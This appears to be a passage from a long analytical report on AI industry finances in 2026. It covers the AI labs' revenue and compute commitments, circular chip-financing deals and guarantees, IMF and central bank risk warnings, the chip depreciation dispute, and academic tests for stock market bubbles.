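Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $67.8 billion, slightly less than its commitments for the next 12 months alone. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, it would need revenue of about $120 billion over those 12 months, 77% more than its third-quarter pace. Revenue was already growing towards that figure, and Sacra puts it at an annual rate of $80 billion in October.

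If growth stopped, Anthropic's $131.8 billion in savings would last less than three years. With revenue steady at $67.8 billion a year and its other cash costs at roughly $18 billion, it would use up about $20 billion of those savings in the first year and about $66 billion in each year after that. The roughly $85 billion it expected to receive from its November share sale and a private placement alongside it would cover little more than another year. This is a rough stress test, since a company in that position would cut other spending and try to renegotiate.

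How much it could cut depends on the contracts. Tom's Hardware lists the terms from the October version of the prospectus, and the table shows six of the largest named deals. SpaceXAI is the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and Nscale is a neocloud.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2bn in rent | Five years per lease | Only after a default |
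| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5bn | July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |

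The SpaceXAI deal gives Anthropic significant flexibility because it costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity.

Anthropic told investors that it has always had more demand than computing power, which is the best argument for signing such contracts. If that continues, a lab with too few chips would lose sales. But Anthropic's commitments through the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year. If compute takes 58% of revenue, the company needs average revenue of around $180 billion a year, 2.7 times its third-quarter pace. Its revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, so the target isn't absurd, but Anthropic must reach that level soon and stay there.

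### OpenAI's larger losses

The journalist Ed Zitron published figures from OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), and the Financial Times verified his report. Revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, while the operating loss grew from $8.78 billion to $20.92 billion. As with Anthropic, the net loss was much bigger, at around $38.5 billion, largely because of an accounting adjustment.

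OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development alone, more than its entire revenue, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. The cost of revenue, mainly the cost of running the models for users, was $7.5 billion, which left OpenAI about 43 cents of each dollar of revenue before other expenses. Only about 50 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users were on paid plans.

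Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI's revenue grew by roughly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. The loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to Kommersant, a Russian newspaper citing The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic's adjusted result, which also excludes pay in shares, was a profit of 15 cents per dollar of revenue. The two labs sell similar products to overlapping customers but have very different finances, which is a reason to be wary of any verdict on "AI companies" as a group.

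OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI told investors that its sales in September 2026 were running at almost $50 billion a year, after earlier indicating a figure close to $70 billion. The gap came mainly from an attempt to match Anthropic's way of counting, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). Anthropic counts the full price that a customer pays through a cloud company and treats the cloud company's fee as a cost, whereas OpenAI leaves such sales out. Reuters puts the fee at about 16% of what Anthropic earns through these partners. If they handle 48% of Anthropic's sales, subtracting the fees would lower its revenue by about 8%.

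Such annual rates usually multiply one month's sales by 12, which makes a fast-growing company's revenue look larger. OpenAI's annual rate is $50 billion, but multiplying its third-quarter revenue by four gives $40 billion.

In a presentation prepared in July 2026 for a computing deal, OpenAI projected that it would spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030, with free cash flow of minus $278 billion over those years. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that the projected cash loss had shrunk from about $305 billion in May even as the spending plan grew, because partners finance much of the building. Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* gives a lower figure for computing through 2030. The two figures may cover different things, since only the larger one explicitly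 includes infrastructure.

The July presentation projects that OpenAI's revenue will rise from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77% a year for four years. Its revenue grew faster than that in 2025, when it more than tripled, but from a much smaller base. Even if it hits the target, OpenAI expects to need hundreds of billions of dollars in outside funding along the way. Its accounts support the fear of a bubble more than Anthropic's do.

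### What the cloud companies need from AI

The labs' suppliers, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, can pay for chips with income from their older businesses, so they could survive mistakes that would ruin a lab. But their roughly $700 billion of capital expenditure in 2026 still has to earn a return. If chips last five years and the cost of capital is 10%, as assumed earlier, that spending must earn about $185 billion a year after running costs for five years. If a third of the money goes on buildings and power equipment that last 20 years, the required return falls to about $150 billion a year. These are upper estimates because not all of the $700 billion is for AI, but next year's spending will require a similar additional return.

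The labs alone do not pay nearly that much yet. Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate. Anthropic's compute bill across all its suppliers was $9.9 billion. The minimum payments it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year over the life of the contracts, a twentieth of the four companies' capital expenditure in 2026. OpenAI's planned spending of $856 billion, or about $171 billion a year, would make a much bigger difference, but it has to raise much of that money first and will spread it over more suppliers.

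Adding the labs' revenue to the cloud companies' AI revenue overstates what the industry earns, because it counts some money twice. When a hospital pays Anthropic $1 and Anthropic pays Amazon 58 cents of it, the two companies record $1.58 in revenue between them, but only $1 has come from outside the industry.

The rest of the return has to come from other companies that rent chips and from the cloud companies' own products. The cloud companies' accounts show little about how much AI adds to income from those products. If a better model makes Meta's advertisements more effective, Meta reports the extra income as advertising revenue. Microsoft may charge more for office software that includes an AI assistant, but accountants can't determine how much of the price customers would have paid without it. AI could therefore be earning these companies more than they report as AI revenue, but if it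 were earning less than they expected, the accounts could hide that too.

Free cash flow depends less on a company's assumptions than profit does. It subtracts the full price of a chip when the company pays for it, while profit subtracts the price gradually over the years the company assumes the chip will last. During a building boom, a company can therefore report rising profits while its free cash flow falls, and how much profits rise depends on that assumption.

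### The depreciation dispute

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgage bonds before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of writing off their chips too slowly. He wrote on X that Nvidia was bringing out new chips every two or three years, yet the companies had lengthened the useful lives they assumed for their chips. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

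Suppose a company buys $60 billion of chips and earns $25 billion a year from them after running costs. If it spreads the price over six years, depreciation is $10 billion a year and it reports an annual profit of $15 billion. If it uses three years, depreciation is $20 billion and profit falls to $5 billion. The company has the same cash in either case. If the chips stop earning after three years, the company that assumed six will have reported $45 billion of profit. It then has to write off the $30 billion still on its books at once, which brings its true profit over the three years down to $15 billion.

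If Burry is right, investors who value a company on its current profit may pay too much for it. The investment itself is also worth less if the chips wear out or fall out of use early. Changing the depreciation schedule alone would not alter what the chips earn.

Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that chips it released in 2020 were still in heavy use. Burry answered that a machine can be in use without being profitable. Nvidia has a financial interest in long estimates, since buyers pay more for chips they expect to keep. The cloud companies also disagreed with each other. At the start of 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development.

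Rental markets give better evidence than either side's assertions. According to Bank of Italy economists' figures for October 2025, the owner of a rack of Nvidia chips would still have earned 10% if the rent had dropped by 70% and the chips had lasted only three years.

Contracts from 2026 also suggest that chips can earn money for more than three years. Anthropic took five-year leases from Broadcom that neither side can cancel without a default, so a well-informed customer expects to want those chips in the fifth year. Anthropic also paid a premium for short-term capacity in the third quarter, and customers will rent old chips when new ones are scarce.

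On this evidence, Burry's estimate of two to three years looks too short, but all of the evidence comes from a period of shortage. If data centre capacity exceeded demand, owners would switch off older chips first because they use more electricity for the same work. A five-year lease also protects the owner only if the tenant can still pay in year five, and much of the industry leases to labs that need further growth to meet their commitments.

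### What customers say they gain

A widely cited study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that 95% of organisations had seen no measurable return on AI, but it predates the models behind most of the labs' 2026 revenue and is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers drew on 52 interviews, a survey of 153 business leaders and a review of about 300 publicly announced projects, which is a small and unrepresentative sample. The figure concerned AI tools built for particular business tasks, and the 95% included organisations that had never tried one. About 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put a tool into full use, so roughly a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. The researchers also found that many employees were using ordinary chatbots at work on their own initiative, a benefit that would not appear in a project's accounts.

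Customers' spending is stronger evidence that they find AI useful. Anthropic's established customers increased their spending ninefold, even though most of them pay by use and could stop at any time. A company might buy a disappointing product once, or keep paying for a year because its directors fear being left behind, but neither explains the increase as easily. Still, Jacobs reports that some business customers object to paying by the token, the small unit of text in which labs measure use, and want clearer proof of returns.

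The directly measured gains from AI are less impressive than the spending on it. The accounting firm PwC reported that it had used Claude to cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days, but PwC also sells services built on Claude, and this gain is measured in time rather than money. In a poll by the software company Zapier, 47% of 500 American executives said their business would stop working properly if its main AI supplier shut down tomorrow. The poll measures dependence, and a company can depend heavily on a tool that has not raised its profits, particularly if its competitors use the same tool and its customers have received the savings through lower prices.

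Whether customers' profits rise matters to the labs' investors over the life of a ten-year contract, because finance directors eventually cut spending they cannot justify. In the shorter term it may not matter, so long as customers keep paying.

### Whether cheaper rivals have reduced prices

Prices for AI models fell during 2026. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.5% of third-quarter sales. In September it released Opus 5.5, which it said cost customers about 40% less per task than the previous version because the model had a lower price and was more efficient. It said it had made such cuts while preserving its margins.

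The accounts are broadly consistent with that statement but leave some room for doubt. If Anthropic had collected the extra $600 million at no extra cost, its adjusted margin in the third quarter would have been about 18%, close to the second quarter's 19%. By this calculation, price cuts could explain much of the decline. But lower prices also attract more use, and the $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity is a much larger item.

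Open-weight models are a plausible cause of the price cuts. Sacra notes that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and that American cloud services host the newer Kimi K3 in the United States without retaining customers' data. That gives American companies one less reason to avoid a Chinese model. But OpenAI was also cutting prices to win business customers from Anthropic, and the accounts do not show how much each factor contributed. In one count of usage on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ninth. Customers also switch for reasons other than price. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product for lawyers.

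Open-weight rivals have not yet taken much of what businesses spend on language models. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86% of business spending on models that companies connect to their own software. Menlo based this partly on a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers. Shares of spending understate the use of cheap models, because a company that moves half its work to a model at a tenth of the price still spends about nine-tenths of its model budget on the expensive one. The estimate also does not show how much the leaders would charge if the cheap models did not exist.

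Anthropic cut its prices while it had more demand than it could serve, when a seller has the least need to do so. Much of the capacity it has ordered arrives from 2027 onwards, and its competitors are building too. If supply catches up with demand, the labs will have to protect their margins without a shortage to keep prices up, just as their largest payments fall due.

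## Loans and contracts: who pays for the data centres

Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so other companies have to borrow to build the data centres. If a lab cannot pay its rent, the terms of the data centre's loans and guarantees determine who loses money.

### How a lab with weak credit gets a data centre

Lenders charge less to finance a data centre if they expect the tenant to pay rent for the full term of the loan. A lab with large losses and a short history cannot give them that confidence by itself. The campus that OpenAI plans to rent in Pike County, Ohio, shows how companies work around this problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio* describes most of the arrangement.

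1. A developer finds land and power and puts up the buildings. In Ohio this is SB Energy. The Japanese investment company SoftBank owns most of it, and OpenAI owns a share.
2. The tenant signs a long lease before the buildings exist. OpenAI's runs for 20 years.
3. The developer borrows from lenders against the promised rent.
4. A richer company promises to cover some of the losses if the tenant fails. In Ohio this guarantor is Nvidia, which is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.
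5. The tenant fills the buildings with chips, which need finance of their own because they go out of date long before the buildings do. Nvidia expects to sell OpenAI the chips and has discussed financing the purchase.

A guarantee lowers the interest rate on a loan. In September 2025, lenders were charging as much as 15% on data centres that depended on startups such as OpenAI, and 6% to 9% on projects with a backer like Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *How Nvidia is Backstopping America's AI Boom*. A developer that borrows $10 billion and repays it in equal instalments over 20 years pays about $1.6 billion a year at 15% and $1.0 billion at 8%. The rent has to cover the extra amount, almost $600 million a year, so a strong guarantor can ask for a lot in return. Nvidia got the exclusive right to supply chips to the first half of the Ohio campus.

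### One circular deal in numbers

In an earlier, simpler plan, Nvidia pledged up to $100 billion to OpenAI in September 2025. Analysts at NewStreet Research estimated that OpenAI would spend $35 billion on Nvidia chips for every $10 billion it received, so it would have to find the other $25 billion itself. Nvidia would report $35 billion of sales and own OpenAI shares that had cost it $10 billion. Its real earnings from the chips would depend on what those shares turned out to be worth.

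| Eventual value of the shares | What Nvidia really receives for the chips | Discount to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $35bn | None |
| $5bn | $30bn | 14% |
| Nothing | $25bn | 29% |

In the last case, Nvidia has cut its price by 29% without changing the invoice. This hidden discount makes its sales and profit margins look better than they are, and investors who expect those margins to continue will pay too much for Nvidia's shares. But the demand is real, because OpenAI still had to raise $25 billion from people who were free to refuse.

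Demand is invented when the supplier's money is the only reason for the purchase. To tell real demand from invented demand, we need to know where the other $25 billion comes from. If ChatGPT subscribers provide it, they wanted the computing and Nvidia sold it at a discount. If the money is instead a loan that Nvidia has guaranteed, Nvidia bears most of the risk of its own sale, so the sale is poor evidence of demand. OpenAI is a mixed case because its customers cover only about half of its costs.

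Some of Nvidia's other deals come closer to invented demand. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy whatever capacity CoreWeave cannot sell, under a $6.3 billion deal that runs until April 2032. If no customers appear, Nvidia will have sold CoreWeave the chips and then paid to use them. In November 2026 Nvidia was also completing a large investment in Thinking Machines Lab, a model developer that spends heavily on computing and has little revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Days as an Open Checkbook for the AI Economy Are Numbered*.

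Announcements can also exaggerate how much money is circulating. News of the $100 billion plan added nearly $160 billion to Nvidia's market value, but Fortune (2025) reported in December that the two companies still had not signed it. Nvidia has since invested less than a third of the planned $100 billion.

### The IMF's study of 14 deals

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and monitors the world's financial system, examined circular deals in its October 2026 stability report. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, a summary of the results by two IMF economists (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), reports that 14 deals since 2023 involved about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue.

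Each dollar of promised revenue therefore came with about 21 cents of equity and 46 cents of debt. Even if the AI companies spent all that money on the promised purchases, they would need another $450 billion. They or their partners would also have to repay the $650 billion of debt with interest. So most of the $1.4 trillion still has to come from customers or new investors.

The risk is concentrated. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that hyperscalers were the leading investors and that the money went to financially weaker AI companies. Those companies owe about $320 billion of the debt, and a handful of them account for most of the financing and promises.

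The IMF looked only at selected deals that companies had made public, so its totals don't measure circular financing across the industry. They also don't show how many of the purchases would have gone ahead if the money had come from someone other than the seller, so we can't separate discounts on those purchases from demand that the seller's financing created.

### What Nvidia promised in Ohio

Nvidia gave SB Energy a residual-value guarantee, a promise that a building will still be worth a set amount if the tenant leaves. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* compares it to the arrangement behind a car lease. For example, if Nvidia guaranteed that a building would be worth at least $10 billion and OpenAI went bankrupt, SB Energy might find a new tenant whose lower rent made the building worth $7 billion. Nvidia would then pay the $3 billion difference.

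Nvidia's payments cannot exceed $105 billion in total, according to a company regulatory filing reported in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026). If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia can take over the lease, have SB Energy look for another tenant, or start a sale. Each guarantee takes effect only once a building is ready for use, from 2028 onwards, and can last 20 years, but it ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. OpenAI has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays out, but that promise will be worth very little if OpenAI is bankrupt.

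Accounts of the deal differ on whether Nvidia is backing OpenAI's rent. People familiar with it told The Wall Street Journal that Nvidia was backing the value of the site but not the rent. But Nvidia's blog post *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes the support as covering "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as the residual value. Nvidia may therefore have to pay some of OpenAI's bills in addition to any loss on the buildings.

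Nvidia had considered a guarantee of about $250 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The final guarantee is much smaller, but it covers only 4.25 of the campus's 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. If the original guarantee was spread evenly over all 8 gigawatts, the smaller coverage accounts for about four-fifths of the reduction. Nvidia may choose to guarantee the rest later.

Investors treated the guarantee as a real risk. In July, Nvidia's shares fell by 5% on news of the $250 billion version. The price of insuring Nvidia's bonds against default made its biggest jump within a day since active trading in that insurance began the previous November, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). Nvidia accepted the risk because it expects $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue from each generation of chips at the site.

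### Broadcom's guarantees for Anthropic

Broadcom, a rival chip company, has guaranteed a much larger part of the borrowing for Anthropic's chips. Hindustan Times reports the terms of two 2026 deals, Project Big Sky and Project North Star. In August Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that Nvidia's support would cover at most 25% of a project's cost. The last row of the table shows that limit applied to Broadcom's deals.

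| | Total | With a guarantee | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Big Sky | $35bn | About $30bn (85%) | About $5bn |
| Project North Star | $63bn | About $47bn (just under 75%) | About $16bn |
| Both, at Nvidia's limit | $98bn | $24.5bn | $73.5bn |

Broadcom has left lenders with about $21 billion of unprotected risk, less than a third of what they would bear under Nvidia's limit. It has also guaranteed chips, which lose value faster than the land, power supply and buildings in Ohio. If chips last only as long as Michael Burry estimates, Broadcom could bear much of the loss.

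However, Anthropic is a stronger tenant for Broadcom than OpenAI is in Ohio. Anthropic's operations generate cash, and its leases with Broadcom last five years, so it has to stay solvent for a much shorter time.

### Nvidia's retreat since August

In August 2026 Nvidia announced a plan with six investment firms, including Apollo, Blackstone and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion for chips and data centres. Nvidia said in its results that the plan was "subject to definitive agreements". According to Hindustan Times, the memorandum was only a few pages long and did not commit the firms to raise any money. By November the firms had not provided any money, and people involved did not expect a first deal before 2027. The $500 billion therefore should not be included in any total of money invested in AI.

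The talks have stalled mainly over the 25% limit. Since early August, lenders have become more doubtful about AI borrowers with low credit ratings and want Nvidia to guarantee more, while Nvidia wants to guarantee less. In August, Huang and his finance chief, Colette Kress, began to question the returns on some deals, and Nvidia paused several of them. In October, Huang told the heads of neoclouds that to get Nvidia's chips they would have to collect payments upfront from their own customers. Huang resigned in November after revelations about his private life, and Kress, who had been sceptical of some of the largest deals, became interim chief executive.

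Tim Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, estimated that a pullback by Nvidia could take $50 billion or more out of the market. Marc Rowan, Apollo's chief executive, said that many neoclouds would lose access to capital without a guarantor. Rowan has an interest in saying this because Apollo would benefit from more guarantees, but the stalled talks support his claim. The neocloud Nscale was still looking for backers for a $45 billion data centre it plans to build for Anthropic in West Virginia.

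Nvidia's retreat will test how much of the demand for computing depends on its support. If neoclouds can collect the upfront payments, customers wanted the computing and Nvidia's support mostly made it cheaper. If they can't and chip orders fall, more of the demand depended on Nvidia than was apparent from its sales figures. A neocloud's failure to borrow would not prove that demand was weak, because lenders may trust the customers but doubt the resale value of the chips.

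Nvidia also has reasons to resume its support. In August Huang told his finance team that major cloud companies were planning to use other chips and that Nvidia had committed to buying more wafers and memory than it needed. A supplier with too much stock is tempted to finance weak customers, and the resulting sales are the least reliable evidence of demand.

### Why lenders and suppliers can lose together

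The IMF says circular deals carry "wrong-way risk", meaning that an investment loses value at the same time as the investor loses the income they expected. The size of the loss depends on why a data centre's tenant fails.

In one scenario for the building that Nvidia guaranteed at $10 billion, OpenAI fails because its customers have moved to Anthropic. Anthropic then needs more computing power and rents the building at almost the old price, so the building is worth $9.5 billion. Nvidia pays the $500 million difference and sells its next chips to Anthropic.

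In the other case, OpenAI fails because customers everywhere are paying less for AI. Other labs are giving up space too, so the building is worth only $5 billion and Nvidia has to pay $5 billion. At the same time, Nvidia's chip orders are falling, its shares in OpenAI may be worthless, and its shares in SB Energy have lost value. Neoclouds that depended on similar tenants may also default.

The lender thought it was protected by the tenant's rent, the building and the guarantor. In a general slump, the rent stops, the building loses value and the guarantor has many other claims to pay. The interest rate may have looked high enough for the risk because the lender judged each protection by how it would perform in normal times.

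### The defence of the deals

Nvidia denies that the Ohio deal is circular financing. "No. OpenAI will pay the lease," it writes in its blog post, adding that its own exposure will shrink as OpenAI pays. On this view, Nvidia has secured scarce land and power for a customer that has signed a 20-year contract. If OpenAI leaves, many other companies could use the site because they already run Nvidia's chips.

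The lease is better evidence of demand than a sales forecast, but its value depends on whether OpenAI can pay the rent. OpenAI expects to need outside funding up to 2030, and the first Ohio buildings open in 2028, so investors may pay part of the early rent.

Scarcity is a strong argument for now, since an empty data centre would probably find a tenant quickly. The guarantee will matter most in the 2030s, when there may be far more capacity. Nvidia says the Ohio site can take several generations of chips, but nobody can yet know whether it will. The Bank of England has warned that some data centres may become outdated because they cannot support newer chips, according to an opinion column in The Indian Express.

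The same column points out that a guarantee of up to $105 billion is not a payment or a loss of that size, so critics who add the full amount to Nvidia's losses are wrong. Defenders who count the guarantee as free are also wrong, because they ignore its expected cost. If Nvidia had a one in ten chance of having to pay $50 billion, that cost would be $5 billion. Nvidia could afford this, with revenue of $96.2 billion in a single quarter of 2026. But the average is less reassuring if Nvidia has to pay in the same year that chip sales collapse.

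### Where the debt sits

The most creditworthy companies have done much of the recent borrowing. By May 2026 hyperscalers had sold about $136 billion of bonds that year, more than in all of 2025, according to the bond manager PIMCO. Companies had sold another $58 billion of bonds tied to data centres. Hyperscalers had also committed to $822 billion of future lease payments that did not yet appear on their balance sheets, up from $675 billion at the end of February.

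PIMCO, which invests in such debt, considers the strongest hyperscalers much safer than telecoms companies were at a similar point in the 1990s boom. But The Indian Express reports that the rating agency S&P expects the six largest hyperscalers to spend more cash than they generate in both 2026 and 2027. They would then have to keep borrowing or draw on savings.

Neoclouds, which rent out computing power for AI, rely more on debt than the largest technology companies and make less profit. Some of the loans behind AI come from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. Pension funds and insurers also invest in private credit, so losses on AI loans could reach people who have never bought a technology share. In the spring of 2026, Apollo, Blackstone, KKR and two other managers limited withdrawals from private credit funds, according to The New Arab. Investors were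 worried about loan quality in general, not only loans to AI companies, but the limits show how hard it can be to withdraw money from such funds in times of stress.

The IMF has become more concerned about an AI downturn as borrowing has grown. In October 2025 its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, argued that a fall in AI shares need not spread through the financial system, because equity had financed most of the boom. *IMF*, an article in the Swedish publication Realtid, contrasts this with the Fund's later warnings. In April 2026 the IMF noted the growing use of circular financing but wrote that the effect of an AI slowdown on financial stability "appears modest currently". By October 2026 it ranked a market fall driven by AI among the three main risks to the financial system.

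Hyperscalers now account for 10% of the investment-grade bonds that companies sell worldwide, up from less than 1% in 2024. Investment-grade bonds are those that rating agencies consider relatively safe. Investors are also borrowing more to buy shares. The IMF cites the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which made large bets on AI with borrowed money. After it lost money in July, its lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell holdings. The Bank of England had also raised concerns in July about borrowing in stock markets and the growth in AI companies' bond sales.

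Neither institution predicted a banking crisis. The IMF tested banks against a hypothetical downturn that combined an AI slowdown with trouble in bond markets, according to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. Banks overall had enough capital to absorb the losses, but banks holding 22% of global banking assets had too little, up from 18% in the previous year's test. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend limiting how much banks can lend to AI companies and private credit funds, and requiring banks to hold more capital against those loans.

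## Share prices: tests for a bubble and the falls of 2026

A company pays its lenders before its shareholders, so share prices react more strongly than the value of loans to changes in what investors expect from AI. Researchers look for bubbles in share prices in two main ways. Some test whether a price has accelerated in a way unusual for an ordinary share. Others count how often an industry's shares crashed after a steep rise.

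### A test for explosive growth

A growing bubble makes a share's price accelerate. The share in the earlier example has a fundamental value of $50 and a bubble component of $20 that grows by 10% a year. Its price rises by 2.9% in the first year. Ten years later, the bubble component makes up half of the price, which rises by 5.1% that year.

Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015), in *Testing for multiple bubbles*, published the best-known test for this pattern, called GSADF. It has five steps.

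1. Take the logarithm of the price, so that equal steps stand for equal percentage changes.
2. Choose a stretch of months and estimate how far each month's change depends on the previous month's level: change = a + b × previous level + effects of recent changes + noise. If b is zero, the level does not help to predict the next change, and the price is a "random walk". If b is positive, a higher price leads to faster growth, which statisticians call explosive.
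3. Divide the estimate of b by its margin of error.
4. Repeat this for every possible start and end date, above a minimum length, and keep the largest result.
5. Do the same for thousands of simulated random walks. The real price fails the test at the 5% level if its result is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

Testing many start and end dates matters because one boom and crash can hide another in a long record. Phillips and colleagues used the method to identify the famous booms in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and an older test found far fewer of them.

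A positive result means the price accelerated in a way that is rare in a random walk. It does not show that investors were irrational, because the test does not compare the price with what the company will earn. Chen and colleagues simulated markets in which a new technology temporarily raised dividends and every share traded at exactly its fundamental value. A test designed to give a false positive 5% of the time did so in 93% of the simulations when applied to prices, and in all of them when applied to price-dividend ratios. Prices had accelerated because investors correctly foresaw the extra dividends.

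### Results for AI shares

Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, applied this kind of test to the Nasdaq index and the "Magnificent Seven": Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla. Chen and colleagues tested the same companies and an inflation-adjusted Nasdaq index, then repeated the test after removing the part of each price that technology could explain. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, used a related test that allows for changing volatility, because a period of volatile trading can be mistaken for a bubble. They added five companies that supply AI chips or software.

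| Study | Data up to | Nasdaq during the AI boom | Companies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues | January 2025 | Bubble | 6 of 7: all but Apple |
| Chen and colleagues, standard test | December 2025 | No bubble | 4 of 7: Microsoft, Alphabet, Tesla, Nvidia |
| Chen and colleagues, adjusted test | December 2025 | No bubble | 2 of 7: Tesla, Apple |
| Sarkar and Wells | 2026 | No bubble | 6 of 12: Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir, Micron |

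The first two rows have opposite results for the Nasdaq, although both come from the same family of test. Basele and colleagues' data start in 2017 and Chen and colleagues' in 1975, so the result may depend on choices unrelated to AI, such as the start date.

The adjusted test is the most serious attempt to deal with false alarms. Chen and colleagues measured how the Nasdaq moved with computing investment, patents and productivity between 2006 and 2019. They used that relationship to estimate what the index should have been worth from 2020 to 2025, then tested the gap between the actual index and the estimate for explosive growth. They found none, and the index was on average about 17% below the estimate. The result held when they varied the years used for the estimate, though a version with nine explanatory variables showed weak signs of explosive growth.

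This result is less reassuring for investors than it looks, because the method is partly circular. In the estimated relationship, a 10% rise in computing investment raises the justified level of the index by about 23%, so if companies are building too many data centres, the overbuilding itself makes share prices look better supported. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They conclude only that no explosive growth remains after the adjustment, and do not claim to have ruled out a bubble.

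The company results have a similar weakness, because Chen and colleagues adjusted each share price for the company's revenue and research spending. Fortune (2026) reports an argument that the bubble may be in technology companies' earnings, with share prices at normal multiples of those earnings. If Nvidia's sales are temporarily high because its customers are overbuilding, its shares can look reasonably priced relative to its revenue and still be far too expensive.

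Sarkar and Wells got positive results mainly for chip companies. An older test that ignores changes in volatility would have flagged 11 of their 12 companies, which suggests that many earlier alarms were false. But their own threshold allows a false alarm about 10% of the time, so they could expect one among 12 companies even if there were no bubbles. When they estimated how explosive each price was, only Micron's range of plausible values lay entirely on the explosive side. A bubble in this sense ends when the price stops accelerating, whether or not it then crashes. They dated the end of Nvidia's bubble to September 2024, yet its shares were at $147 that November, up from $18 in January 2023.

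### How often booms end in a crash

The count of 40 American booms mentioned earlier comes from *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018). The title refers to Eugene Fama, who argued that nobody had found a reliable way to identify bubbles in advance. The researchers divided American shares into 48 industries and looked for those that had gained at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a gain over five years, to exclude industries only recovering from a slump. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the next two years.

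They then repeated the count with other thresholds.

| Minimum rise over two years | Booms | Ended in a crash | Average return over the next two years, compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | +3% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | +1% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10% |

An industry picked at random had a 14% chance of a crash within two years, but of 15 industries whose share prices had risen 150%, 12 crashed.

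Even so, later returns were not clearly poor. Of the 40 industries whose prices rose 100%, the 21 that crashed lost 42% on average over two years and the other 19 gained 46%, so the overall average was about zero. Returns were worse after the steepest rises, but with so few cases, most of the difference could be chance. Fama was therefore largely right that a steep rise does not predict a low average return, though it does predict a higher risk of a crash.

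Anyone betting on a crash also has to withstand any losses until it comes. Computer hardware shares passed the 100% mark in March 1999 and rose another 113% over the next 17 months before they fell by 68%. The industries that crashed rose another 30% on average before falling.

These figures are a reason for caution about AI, but the 80% rate does not apply directly to a company like Nvidia, because it describes whole industries and single shares rise and fall more sharply. The 15 cases are also not independent, because several industries boomed together in the late 1920s and late 1990s. Outside the United States, the researchers found 51 rises of at least 150%, of which 67% ended in a crash.

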